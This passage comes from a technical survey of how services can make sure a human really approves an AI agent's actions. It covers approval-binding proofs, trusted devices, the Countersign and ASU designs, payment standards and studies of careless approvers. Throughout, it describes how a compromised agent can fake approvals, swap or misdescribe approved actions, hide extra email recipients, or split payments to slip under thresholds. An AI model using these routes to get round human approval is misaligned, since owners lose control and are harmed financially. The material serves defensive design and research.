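- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the person approves an action, the service accepts the approval.
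- **Approval-binding.** Whatever the agent does, the service never accepts an approval of an action unless the person received a request for that action and approved it.

Approval-binding has to hold even if the agent interferes with enrollment, starts many requests at once and chooses their contents. Even if the person approves many other actions, the agent must not be able to turn any of those approvals into one for an action the person refused. The definition doesn't cover replay, so if each approval should count only once, the service has to add a fresh number to each request.

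The model also covers only gates that a service enforces. A gate on the agent's own machine, such as Muse's Sentinel, fits the model only if something isolated from the agent fills the service's role.

### Why the agent's platform isn't enough

Suppose there is no trusted device, so the platform carries everything between the person and the service. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can then have both properties. Take any protocol that works for honest users. The agent can defeat it like this:

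1. The agent runs the platform's usual software, along with a copy of the procedure that the protocol gives the person, such as "read the code and type it in".
2. It asks the service for an action.
3. When the service sends a request for approval, the agent passes the request to the copy and shows the person nothing.
4. The copy follows the procedure for saying yes.
5. The agent sends the result to the service.

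The service receives exactly the messages it would have received if the person had approved. Completeness requires the service to accept those messages when the approval is genuine, so it also accepts them here. But the person never saw a request, so the protocol isn't approval-binding.

The copy only has to do what the protocol requires of someone who has already decided to say yes, and it doesn't simulate the person's mind. For the wallet, the copy only has to move a code from an email into a box. Longer codes or a second email don't help, because the agent can pass those to the copy as well.

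The proof assumes that the agent can do whatever the protocol requires of the person. A puzzle that only people could solve would be an exception, and CAPTCHAs are supposed to be such puzzles. But Breckenridge and colleagues expect that their agents could have solved all 23 of the Amazon CAPTCHAs at which the researchers stopped the runs. Even if no agent could solve a puzzle, a correct answer wouldn't prove that the owner had approved the payment, because the agent could show its owner the puzzle without mentioning the payment.

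### Secrets the agent has never seen

The most important assumption is that the person and the service start without a shared secret. If they have one, the proof fails because the agent's copy doesn't contain it. Basin and colleagues show that if the person and the server share just two random secrets that the computer between them has never seen, the person can send one to communicate the other, and the computer learns nothing useful.

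A secret shared between the owner and the service can get around the impossibility result only if it works once and for one particular action. If the owner types a reusable password on the agent's computer, the agent has it and can use it for the next request. A one-time code prevents that reuse, but the agent can still apply it to the wrong action. If the owner types a code to approve a cap of $20, the agent can hold it back and submit it with a request for $2,000, unless the service accepts that code only for the $20 cap.

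Printed codes can meet both requirements. Basin and colleagues use the example of SureVote, a voting system in which the election authority gives each voter a sheet with a different random code for every candidate. The voter types the chosen candidate's code into an untrusted computer. Whoever controls the computer can't tell which candidate the code stands for or guess another candidate's code.

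A wallet provider could mail its customers a similar sheet with codes for a few cap sizes, though not for every possible payment. Most customers would need the sheet in front of them, because few people could memorize even a short list of codes. Basin and colleagues count such a sheet as a trusted device, so in practice the exception still requires something the agent can't reach.

### The condition for a trusted device

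Breckenridge and colleagues' main result, Theorem 7, specifies what the device has to provide. Let H be the person (the human), S the service and T the trusted device, and let H→T be the channel from the person to the device. A protocol with both properties exists if and only if

(T→H ∈ {confidential, secure} or H→T ∈ {authentic, secure})

and

(S→T ∈ {confidential, secure} or T→S ∈ {authentic, secure}).

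The device must be able to either show the person something the agent can't read or receive something from the person that the agent can't forge. The service must also be able to either send the device something the agent can't read or receive something from the device that the agent can't forge.

Either kind of channel between the person and the device allows a simple protocol. If the agent can't forge what the person sends, the person tells the device which action they approve, and the device signs it. If the agent can't read what the device displays, the device can display the action with a fresh random code. The person types both into the agent's computer, which passes them to the device, and the device signs only if they match its record. The agent can't supply the code until the person types it, and it can't then use the code for another action because the device has recorded which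 action the code belongs to.

If the agent can read everything the device displays and forge everything the person sends back, it can intercept the request as before and answer it using its copy of the person's procedure.

The condition on the device and the service prevents the agent from impersonating the device. During enrollment, the service must obtain the public key that verifies the device's signatures. If the agent can substitute its own public key, the service will accept the agent's signatures as the device's from then on. An authentic channel from the device prevents this substitution. A confidential channel to the device also works, because the service can send the device a secret, which the device can use to authenticate its public key.

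After enrollment, the signed approval can travel back through the agent's computer, because the agent can block the approval but can't change what was signed. A separate approval channel therefore doesn't need its own network, but its security depends on where it ends and who can read or forge its messages.

The proof assumes that codes cannot be guessed and signatures cannot be forged. Real codes can be guessed with some small probability, so a service would still have to limit the number of guesses.

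### Three gates for the same wallet

If the agent can read the emailed code, the wallet has no trusted device. The impossibility result then applies directly, so the provider can't fix this approval step by improving the email.

A security key without a screen is a real improvement because the provider can confirm that the signing key is inside genuine hardware, and the agent can't press the button. But like a passkey, the security key doesn't display what it signs. The agent could display a request to raise the cap to $20 while the key signs a request to remove the cap. The agent would then have chosen what the person's press approved, so the condition on the person and the device fails.

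A hardware wallet with a screen can meet both conditions. It displays a request, such as "Raise the daily cap to $1,000", on its own screen and signs it only after the owner presses the wallet's buttons. An agent can make the request appear, but it must then wait for the owner's decision.

If the owner's texted codes go only to a phone that the agent can't read, the channels from the service to the phone and from the phone to the owner are confidential. That is enough under Theorem 7, as long as the text names the action and the service accepts the code only for that action. But Breckenridge and colleagues grade each channel by what the service can verify, so they class a texted code as insecure throughout.

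### Screens, buttons and keys

A device's screen can be trusted, private, both or neither. The screen is trusted if the agent can't show the person a false request that appears to come from the device, whether by drawing over the screen or by imitating it. It is private if the agent can't read what it displays. A phone screen may be trusted without being private, because accessibility tools can read other apps' windows even when nothing is drawn over them.

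An input is trusted if software can't operate it. The buttons on a hardware wallet and a fingerprint sensor wired to secure hardware both qualify, but the touchscreen on a phone that the agent can operate doesn't.

A trusted button works only with a trusted screen, because otherwise the person can't be sure which action they are approving. The security key fails for the same reason. A trusted keypad is enough without a trusted screen if the person enters the whole action on it, because the device then receives the action directly from the person.

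Besides a good screen and keypad, the service must have a way to tell whether it is dealing with the device or the agent. Attestation is signed evidence from the device's maker that a key was created inside the device. It also states how the key may be used. The service checks this evidence by following a chain of signatures from the new key back to a public key that the maker publishes. The secret behind an authenticator app can't be attested this way, because the service creates it and sends it to the phone, and somebody could have copied it on the way.

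The attestation should also show whether the owner can copy the key out of the device. Many cryptocurrency wallets allow this by giving the owner a recovery phrase, a list of words for rebuilding the keys if the wallet breaks. But if the owner types those words into the agent's computer, the agent can rebuild the keys too.

### Weak and strong forms

A service's assumptions about the owner determine whether an exportable key is acceptable. Breckenridge and colleagues define two forms of their goal, "inalienable human-in-the-loop" (I-HITL). A device provides the weak form if it meets the conditions of Theorem 7 as long as the owner uses it as intended, and the strong form if it meets them even when the owner tries to delegate approval to the agent.

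The strong form prevents an owner from claiming afterward that the agent approved an action without them, though the owner can still approve something foolish. A bank protecting a customer from a misbehaving agent may need only the weak form. The strong form is more useful to an employer or regulator that requires a person to check each action.

The strong form has limits too. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that nobody builds a machine to press the button for the agent. An owner could also hand the device to a friend, unless the device checks a fingerprint or face every time.

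They classify the devices and methods as follows:

| Trusted device | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token that banks give customers | Strong | Displays the action, needs a PIN on its own keypad, and has an attested key that can't leave it |
| Ledger hardware wallet with the Countersign app | Strong | Displays the action, needs a press on the device, and has an attested key that can't leave it |
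| Phone with the Countersign app | Strong, if the operating system is intact | Needs a fingerprint or face, and the service can check the key |
| Handheld bank card reader | Weak | The owner types in the payment, but could leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN |
| Security key without a screen | Neither | The owner can't see what it signs |
| World app, which certifies that its user is a unique human | Neither | The owner approves with a tap, which software can imitate |
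| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Neither | An agent that reads the activation code can enroll a key of its own |
| Authenticator app | Neither | The agent can copy the secret when the owner sets up the app |
| Code by text or email | Neither | The agent may be able to read the code, and there is no key to check |

The methods classed as "neither" vary widely in how hard they are for an agent to misuse. Any agent that can read the inbox can use an emailed code, but to use a security key it has to deceive someone who is present. The classification shows which devices withstand an agent with full control of the computer, and a service facing a less capable agent could reasonably accept some that don't.

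Among the methods people already use, push-approval apps come closest to meeting these requirements. A service could get the strong form on Android if it trusted Duo to check each phone, display the right text and report honestly, but it would have no proof of this to show anyone else.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues found that, apart from their own app, only the standalone devices in the table's first, second and fourth rows could meet the conditions, and the Ledger needed new software. They therefore built Countersign, a prototype that turns an Android phone, an iPhone or a Ledger into a trusted device. Each app has only about 150 lines of core code, with about 1,000 more on the service's side.

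On Android, enrollment works like this:

1. The service sends the phone a random challenge.
2. The phone creates a signing key in secure hardware and returns the matching public key, with an attestation tied to the challenge.
3. The service checks that the key can't leave the hardware, that the genuine Countersign app created it, and that the phone's owner has to authenticate before using it.

To approve an action, the owner reads it in the app and scans a fingerprint or face. The phone then signs the exact text the app displayed, and the service checks the signature.

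The secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen at the time. Linking the match to what the screen showed depends on the app and on Android, so Countersign requests a new report from Google with every approval. The report covers whether the phone runs an unmodified, recently patched system and whether the app matches the version on Google Play. The app also blocks other apps from drawing over its approval screen. Some apps may still be able to read the screen, but this doesn't let them approve anything.

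Apple gives the service less evidence. The service can confirm that the genuine app holds a key on a genuine Apple device, but it can't rule out that the phone has been jailbroken (stripped of Apple's software restrictions). It also has to trust the app to require Face ID for each signature. Apple issues its attestation once, so the service gets no sign if somebody compromises the phone after enrollment. Google's reports partly address this problem, but Android checks its system files only when the phone starts.

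The Ledger version doesn't depend on a phone's operating system. A secure chip runs the app, and the agent can't run code on the device. But the owner has to buy this extra device and keep it nearby.

Relying on a phone's operating system may become harder in Europe, where the European Commission is requiring Google to give outside AI agents deeper access to Android. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) object that any app could read the screen, and that owners could bypass the safeguards and let any app operate the phone. Both work on Android security at Google, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. Even if they are right, Countersign would probably still work, because an agent that can read and tap the screen still can't supply a fingerprint. It would be at risk if the new access let an agent alter the approval screen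 or the system beneath it.

### Enrolling the right phone

Attestation can show that a key is in a genuine phone, but not that the phone belongs to the right person. Breckenridge and colleagues treat this as a setup problem. For example, the owner might enroll the phone before the agent gets access to anything, or the phone might collect a biometric to share with the service.

A service could easily get enrollment wrong. Suppose Circle adopted Countersign but let customers enroll a phone with an emailed code. A thief who had misled the agent could use that code to enroll the thief's own phone, then use it to approve a higher cap. Every signature would be valid, and the attestation would correctly show that each came from a genuine phone.

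If the owner loses the phone, Countersign has no way to recover the signing key, because an owner who could export a backup could also give it to an agent. The owner has to enroll a new phone, so recovery is only as safe as enrollment. Ordinary authenticator apps often fall back on text messages or backups, which helps people who lose their phones but gives an agent another route to approval.

### Android's protected prompt

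Android once had a feature that would have removed much of Countersign's dependence on the operating system. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a prompt that runs in a protected part of the processor on supported phones, starting with Android 9. When the feature appeared, Google (2018) promised that even a compromised operating system could not "fool the user into authorizing anything".

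To use Android's confirmation prompt, an app passes it a short text, such as a payment and its recipient, and a random number from the service. If the person agrees, the phone signs a response containing the text and the number. The developer reference, *ConfirmationPrompt*, says the service should compare the signed text with the text it expected, because the person approved only that text. Android's documentation also warns developers not to assume that the prompt is confidential. The prompt can therefore be treated only as an authentic channel, which is enough under Theorem 7 when the person's answer is also protected.

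Few phone makers or app developers adopted Android Protected Confirmation. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's code, gives the reasons for withdrawing it. Each phone maker had to write and maintain its own protected display software, which was expensive, and app developers preferred other methods, even though the note describes them as "less secure than Trusted UI" (the protected display).

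It is unclear whether Android Protected Confirmation is deprecated. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records a change that removed the deprecation notice, describing it as an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Android's reference page, last updated in February 2026, still explains how to use the prompt and has no such notice. However, Breckenridge and colleagues describe the feature as deprecated and ask for its return.

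A service can't count on its customers' phones supporting the prompt. The prompt may also be unavailable while accessibility services are running, and many phone agents depend on those services. An owner might therefore be unable to use the prompt while an agent is operating the phone, which is when it would be most useful.

### Does a second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether moving approvals to a phone makes them safer and found no measurable difference. In one version of the approval system, the owner approved a request on a phone, which signed it with a passkey. In the other, trusted software displayed the same request on the computer where the agent ran, with no second device or signature.

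The two versions gave the same results in 137 of 140 comparisons based on scripted attacks and in every comparison based on AgentDojo, a public set of tests of whether injected instructions can take over an agent.

The three exceptions came from another difference between the versions: only the phone version let the approver choose "allow similar" to cover later requests. The success rate of the attack that tried to exploit this option fell from 20% to zero with a simulated approver who sometimes missed details. It rose from 30% to 70% with a careless one, who accepted the option and so approved the later requests too.

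This can be reconciled with Theorem 7, under which a trusted device is essential, because Kodathala and colleagues compromised the agent in their tests "but never the host's display" (the host is the computer the agent ran on). The agent could lie about its actions or swap one for another, but it couldn't draw over the approval request or press the button.

That protected display counts as a trusted device under Breckenridge and colleagues' definition, which allows secure hardware attached to the agent's own computer and so doesn't require a second device. The two results are compatible. A phone adds little protection against the attacks in the tests if the computer has a screen and a button that the agent can't access, but without them no approval on that computer is safe.

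Such a screen and button may not exist for every agent. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a proposal for displaying approval requests on the agent's own machine, assumes that a trusted display is available for any browser-based agent and for most computer-use agents. This is reasonable for an agent confined to a web page, because the page can't draw over the browser's own controls. The assumption is much more doubtful for an agent that operates the whole desktop, since the agent can click on the browser's controls just as its owner does. Windows and macOS provide protected prompts, but only for a few kinds of request.

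Kodathala and colleagues think a second device is worthwhile when somebody may compromise the agent's computer, or when the owner or service will later need to prove the approval to someone else. The first case includes most personal agents that run on their owner's laptop. A company has more reason to do without the phone if it runs its agents in a sealed environment and handles approvals in a separate program the agents can't operate. The wallet's owner probably carries a suitable phone already, so most of the extra work falls to Circle, which would have to change how it enrolls customers and checks their approvals.

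## Making the approval cover the exact action

An agent that can't reach the approval channel may still write the description of the action that the owner sees there. The owner then approves the description, which may not match the action itself. This can happen even when the owner reads the request on a genuine phone and approves it with a real fingerprint.

A wallet provider can write the approval request itself fairly easily because it knows what a spending cap is. This is harder for agents that work with files, email and commands, because the software asking for approval often relies on the agent to explain what it is about to do. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, reports that the security company Checkmarx got coding agents to display harmless-looking requests while harmful commands ran. The agents' makers classed this as outside the threats they defend against.

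### An email with a second recipient

Kodathala and colleagues give an example. A user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss. Someone has compromised the agent, and it blind-copies an outside address. Its approval request correctly lists the file, the boss's address and the subject line, but leaves out the blind copy.

Every word of that request is true, so even a careful reader would find nothing to object to. Moving the request to a phone wouldn't help, because the phone would display the same words.

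Action binding ties an approval to one exact action. Here the approval would cover an email with a particular text, attachment and full list of recipients. If the agent added the outside address after the user approved, the approval would no longer match and the email wouldn't go out. Bound approvals are usually also single-use, so the agent can't send the email twice, and they expire, so the agent can't save one for next month.

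None of this helps if the blind copy was there from the start, because the approval would then be tied to an email with a second recipient the user hadn't seen. The request also needs trusted rendering, in which software outside the agent's control produces the description from the action itself, so that the user sees both addresses.

How much the description should include depends on what could go wrong. UT Austin's *Authorization Boundaries*, a set of teaching slides, uses the example of an agent publishing a make-up quiz. The approval names the quiz, the one student who may take it, and the opening and closing times. It also contains a fingerprint of the questions, so nobody can change them later, and requires that the quiz still be unpublished and unattempted when the action runs.

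### Signed documents and European payments

The idea that an approval should cover the exact action is older than AI agents. A digital signature covers the data in a file, but the person signing sees only what their software displays. If the software displays a contract for $1,000 but signs one for $10,000, the signature is valid even though the signer was cheated. Engineers call the requirement that the displayed data match the signed data "what you see is what you sign". Hardware wallets with their own screens meet this requirement.

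Weng applies this to agents and points out two complications. The part of an agent that writes the summary is also the part that may be compromised. And a payment's data translates easily into an amount and a payee, but an agent's action may be a command whose effect isn't obvious even to a programmer.

Payment law has a narrower version of this, called dynamic linking. Article 5 of the EU's technical standards, the same 2018 regulation that requires independent factors, applies it to remote payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate the code. For example, a code issued for a $40 payment to a florist can't be used to send $400 to someone else.

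Article 5 would have fixed many of the codes described earlier, but it covers only payments, and only the amount and payee of each. Kodathala and colleagues compared an approval screen limited to those two facts with one that displayed everything. With a simulated approver who sometimes missed details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on the limited screen and 6% on the full one. The limited screen never showed an email's extra recipient or altered text, because neither is an amount or a payee.

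### A design that binds and displays the action

To test these ideas, Kodathala and colleagues built a system called Agent Step-Up, or ASU. Its main part is a gateway, a program on a separate machine through which the agent's serious actions must pass. The agent can't send email or make payments itself, because only the gateway holds the credentials. An approval goes like this:

1. The agent sends the gateway a request to use a tool, with an explanation if it likes.
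2. The gateway rewrites the request as a fixed description. This includes the tool, every detail of the action, all the recipients, accounts or files it affects, and an expiry time. The agent's explanation isn't part of it.
3. The gateway computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the description changes.
4. A policy allows the action, refuses it or asks the owner. If it asks, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
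5. The owner opens an approval page on their phone. The page comes directly from the gateway, which draws a card from the stored description.
6. If the owner approves, the phone's passkey signs a message containing the digest, the reference number and a random number that the gateway never reuses.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the description it stored.

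The last step provides most of the protection. ASU runs its own copy of the action, so the agent has no opportunity to swap it. If the agent sends different details along with the reference number, the gateway refuses to run anything. Many other systems compare the action with the approval and then run whatever the agent has just sent.

The same action can be written in several ways, so the gateway has to put its description in a standard form. It converts email addresses to lower case and works out which file a path leads to. It also rejects any field that the tool's definition doesn't list, so the agent can't add one that the approval card has no place to show.

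The card's title lists every recipient, and the card makes invisible characters visible. Long text gets a warning and a button to expand it, so an agent can't push the important part off the screen. Names that the agent chose appear in a separate area, where they can't be mistaken for the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation goes in a closed box marked as untrusted.

The gateway also writes the terms of the "allow similar" option, and the owner's signature covers them. Only the amount, up to a cap, and some free text may vary, while the recipient or account stays fixed. The permission has an expiry and a maximum number of uses.

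The gateway adds very little delay. It answers a request in about 3.5 milliseconds and verifies a signature in about the same time, not counting network delay or the time the owner spends reading.

### What binding and display each prevent

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a compromised agent tried to misuse approvals. Some of the agents swapped the action after the owner approved it, used one approval twice, or extended a permission to a new recipient. These attacks always worked against an approval that covered a whole session, but never against ASU with a simulated approver who sometimes missed details. One-time codes also never stopped a swap.

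As the researchers acknowledge, that result follows almost directly from the design, because an approval for one action can't authorize another if the software checks properly. The display is more interesting because the outcome there depends on what somebody reads.

The test used 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected instruction from AgentDojo. The agent claimed to be doing the user's task while it requested the injected action. When the approver saw the agent's description, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card, 3% did, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

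The approver in that comparison was a program that checked everything it saw against the task and never missed a difference. Kodathala and colleagues also tested one that accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. With that approver, 54% of attacks succeeded with or without the card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%.

This is a good argument for leaving the explanation out when the stakes are high. The owner loses some context but can always ask the agent what it is doing. ASU's compromise is to keep the explanation in a closed box. How well that works depends on how people use the box, which these experiments did not test because every approver was a script or an AI model.

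### AI models as approvers

Some agents already send their approval requests to a second AI model instead of a person, as Codex can. Kodathala and colleagues therefore tested 15 current models from nine companies in that role. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked a little suspicious, such as a large payment the user had asked for.

| What the model saw | Attacks it refused | Harmless requests it refused |
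|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The card drawn from the action | 98% | 16% |

All 15 models approved the email with the blind copy when they saw only the agent's description. One model's stated reason was "The action matches the user's request exactly". All 15 refused it when they saw the card, and that same model then cited the extra recipient. The choice of display made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. The best model caught 52% of attacks from the descriptions, while the worst caught 90% from the cards.

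Most of the 16% refusal rate on harmless requests comes from the way the researchers wrote the tests. They used stand-in text such as "report placeholder" for the contents of messages, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the stated reason was that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of a report. Without those, the models would have refused about 2% of harmless requests. Still, a card that shows more gives an approver more to misunderstand, and real emails contain plenty that looks odd to an outsider.

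The models did worst on cards where the agent had replaced a detail with something plausible, such as an account number with two digits reversed, catching 88% of them. Unlike the gullible script, the models relied very little on the agent's explanation when they also had the facts. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model.

So an AI reviewer with a good card might be a useful filter, particularly for requests the owner would otherwise never look at, but it can't replace the owner's consent. It has what the user typed and must infer the rest. Microsoft's approval design for its agent toolkit, the strongest outside design that Kodathala and colleagues tested, doesn't accept a model's opinion in place of a required human approval.

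### What the guarantees assume

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that ASU runs only what the owner approved and runs it once per approval. The main proof rests on three assumptions:

- The owner decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner's device can register the first passkey.
- The approval page displays the same action that it asks the passkey to sign.

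Dropping any one of them brings an attack back. For example, if the owner believes the agent's explanation, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while the card lists 500 to somebody else. The owner taps, the signature correctly covers the payment of 500, and the record will contain good evidence that the owner approved it.

Passkeys don't display what they sign, so a dishonest gateway operator could serve a page that shows the owner one action and gets a signature for another. The agent can't do this as long as it can't reach the gateway or the phone, but the owner still has to trust the operator.

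Weng sets out the assumptions for coding agents, where the display is hardest to get right. The approval screen has to derive its description from the real action and include everything relevant to security. It also has to reach the person through a channel the agent can't access, and the action that runs has to be the one the person approved. Weng built the software that interprets and displays commands, and the check that ties each approval to a specific command. Weng assumes the rest, including that no command can run without passing through the software.

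No program can work out what every command will do, so Weng settles for a weaker goal. The software should label any command it can't analyze as impossible to inspect, and it should never present a dangerous command as safe.

One of the two public collections of commands used to test the prototype lists 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary programs on Unix-type computers. The prototype flagged 90% of them and let 10% through without a warning. It identified a specific danger in only about 30% of the full list and labeled another 60% as impossible to inspect.

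On the second collection, which contains 28,798 examples of normal use, the prototype would have interrupted the user for 96% of the commands, and it couldn't inspect 87% of them. Both problems come from its list of trusted programs. A longer list means fewer interruptions but more missed abuses, since every abuse the prototype missed used a program on the list.

An approval for a payment or an email is therefore much more reliable than an approval for a command, because a person can read the handful of fields in an email. Until there is a better way to explain commands, developers are better off giving an agent a narrow tool, such as "publish this quiz", instead of a general command line if the job permits it.

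### What agent software does by default

Most developers use the approval step that comes with a runtime, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools, rather than writing their own. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, testing nine and reading the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They left out Claude Code, the command-line version of Codex, and Cursor.

The researchers could measure action binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three bound the approval to the action, and one did so partly. In the other four, somebody with access to the paused task could change what ran after the person had approved it. One of these flaws was already public, and the researchers found it still present in a release newer than those the original report listed as affected.

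Single use also failed in five mechanisms when somebody restored the task to an earlier saved state. An approval that worked only once in normal operation then worked again. Restoring a saved state is routine after a crash, so this could happen without an attacker.

Most of the runtimes lacked trusted rendering. They pass the details of an action to the developer, who decides how to present them. Only OpenClaw came with a card that exposed hidden characters and limited length. The researchers judged that no runtime produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

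A careful team can improve on these defaults. But a developer who adds an approval step from one of these runtimes and sees it pause as expected could easily assume that the pause covers more than it does.

### Existing standards

Standards matter here because the agent, the service and the approval screen often come from different companies. The main standards differ considerably in what the person sees and what happens after they approve or refuse.

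| Standard | What the person sees | What the person signs | What ties the answer to the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests | A message and details sent by the software that wants approval | Nothing | The service has to compare the action with the approved details |
| Agent Payments Protocol, person present | The final purchase | The purchase | The shop checks it against its own copy |
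| Agent Payments Protocol, person absent | Limits on a future purchase | The limits | The shop and the payment provider check that the purchase fits |
| MCP elicitation, form mode | A message written by the tool's server | Nothing | Nothing in the standard |
| MCP elicitation, URL mode | A web page that the server chooses | Depends on the page | Left to the server |

CIBA, or Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets software ask for approval on a person's own device while they are doing something else. South recommends it for agents that work for hours or days, because the agent can continue other tasks while it waits for an answer. The request can include a short message from the agent, which South sees as helpful context. It is helpful if the agent is honest, but a compromised agent can again mislead the person about the action they are approving.

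Rich Authorization Requests replaces vague permissions with specific fields, such as an amount and an account. The software making the request still fills in these fields, but if the same fields determine both what the person sees and what the approval allows, an agent that misdescribes its action gets approval only for the action it described. This works only if the fields include everything important and the service checks them. The person's approval produces a token but no signature from the person, so settling a later dispute depends on the token issuer's records.

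Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) goes further. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop first signs the contents of the basket. The agent passes the signed basket to a "trusted surface", a screen where the user reads and signs it. Before completing the sale, the shop checks the user's approval against the basket it created. This check would fail if the agent had changed the basket in between.

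The trusted surface can't use a language model for any of its work. This rule is sensible, but it only covers what runs the screen. A computer-use agent might still click on it unless the screen is on a device the agent doesn't control.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the part of Google's sample implementation that checks a payment against limits the user has signed. That check rejected payments to a different payee under an approved name, and attempts to extend the limits to another payee or currency. The display was weaker because the sample card identified the payee by a name the shop could choose, while the signature covered an account identifier. Two different payees could therefore look the same on the card. A company that builds its own card can fix this.

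AP2 lets users sign limits in advance for purchases made while they are absent, and the agent then signs the purchase with its own key. A user might allow up to $100 for running shoes from a particular shop. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry and forbids the agent from reusing the limits unless the shop has rejected its previous attempt. But the agent itself has to follow this last rule. Kodathala and colleagues found that if the developer hadn't kept a running total, two payments that were each within the budget could both pass and together exceed it.

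The signed approvals are also meant as evidence. The parties may need to check the signatures long after the sale, so UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into a wider shopping standard, requires everyone to put the data into one standard form before signing.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, connects AI models to outside tools. Its "elicitation" feature lets a tool's server ask the user a question partway through a task. In form mode, the question appears in the agent's own application. When Kodathala and colleagues tested this mode, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both payments went through when the user accepted.

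MCP's November 2025 specification forbids servers from using form mode to request passwords or credentials that authorize transactions. They must instead use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page outside the application. This keeps secrets away from the agent unless the page opens in a browser the agent controls. But a plain "yes" to a payment isn't a credential, so the rule doesn't obviously cover it.

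URL mode also leaves the server to tie the approval to the exact action. Under MCP's July 2026 revision, the application no longer gets a message when the user has finished on the web page, and finds out by sending its original request again. The server must then check that the repeated request matches what the user approved. If it stores only the fact that the user said yes, it could run a different action.

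The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, may eventually unify some of this work. In April 2026, it announced one working group on how agents authenticate and assigned another to write specifications for agents' payments (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 sets out what the user allowed, while Verifiable Intent lets banks and shops check the evidence for themselves.

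One of the FIDO Alliance's aims is to let users give agents instructions that a service can verify. That would suit the wallet provider well, but the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still in development. In September, its chief executive was still calling for open standards in the World Economic Forum article *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). EMVCo, the card networks' technical body, has released its own draft for comment. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal, is closer to ASU because the approver signs the exact action and the system records that the approval has been used.

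### Approved steps that add up to something else

Even when each approval covers an exact action, the approved actions can together break a rule the owner set, and better approval cards don't prevent this. Suppose an owner has told an agent never to let the customer list leave the company. On Monday the agent asks to save the list in a project folder, and the owner agrees. On Thursday it asks to share the folder with a contractor. Both requests are accurate and the owner might reasonably approve each one, but together they give the contractor the list.

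*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a system for this problem. Like Zhu and Wang's scheme, the system tracks where data came from, but it also shows the person what the next action would complete. On Thursday, the owner would see that sharing the folder would send out the customer list. In the paper's tests, the system greatly reduced the number of harmful actions that ran. It relies on trustworthy records of the agent's earlier steps.

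Money is easier to track. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to move $500 by splitting it into ten $50 payments, each too small to need approval. The agent succeeded every time when the gateway only checked each payment separately, but never when the gateway also limited the total. The wallet's $10 daily cap also limits total spending, so a request to raise it deserves more careful approval than any single purchase.

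## The person who approves: attention and delegation

Suppose the wallet provider has fixed its approval step. A request to raise the cap to $1,000 appears on a phone the agent can't reach, the provider wrote the text itself, and the phone signs only after a fingerprint scan. The owner is cooking dinner and has already approved four other requests in the past hour. They touch the sensor without reading the request, which produces a valid signature, so the cap goes up.

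A secure channel can prove that the owner approved a request, but it doesn't ensure that the owner read it first, understood what the action would do, or wanted that to happen. The owner may have approved it just to make the prompts stop.

An owner can have one of these without the others. A programmer might read a command carefully without knowing what it will do, because the command runs a script that could contain anything. A tired owner might understand a request and approve it just to stop being asked.

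Proof that someone approved a request therefore doesn't show that they considered it. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge this about Countersign's signatures and leave rubber-stamping out of their model. AWS advises companies to log who approved each action, when the request was sent and when the answer came back. Those times can sometimes reveal a careless approval, such as a long contract approved in two seconds. But a ten-minute gap doesn't show that the approver read the request carefully, because they may have been away from their phone.

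### How people answer approval requests

Some of the highest approval rates come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A careful person would also approve about 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may be more willing to engage with a plan than with a single command, although people also reject plans because they prefer another approach.

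Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

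Anthropic published these results to support making automated review the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. That may partly explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain the decline, since the setting was just as artificial at the start of a session as at the end.

People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

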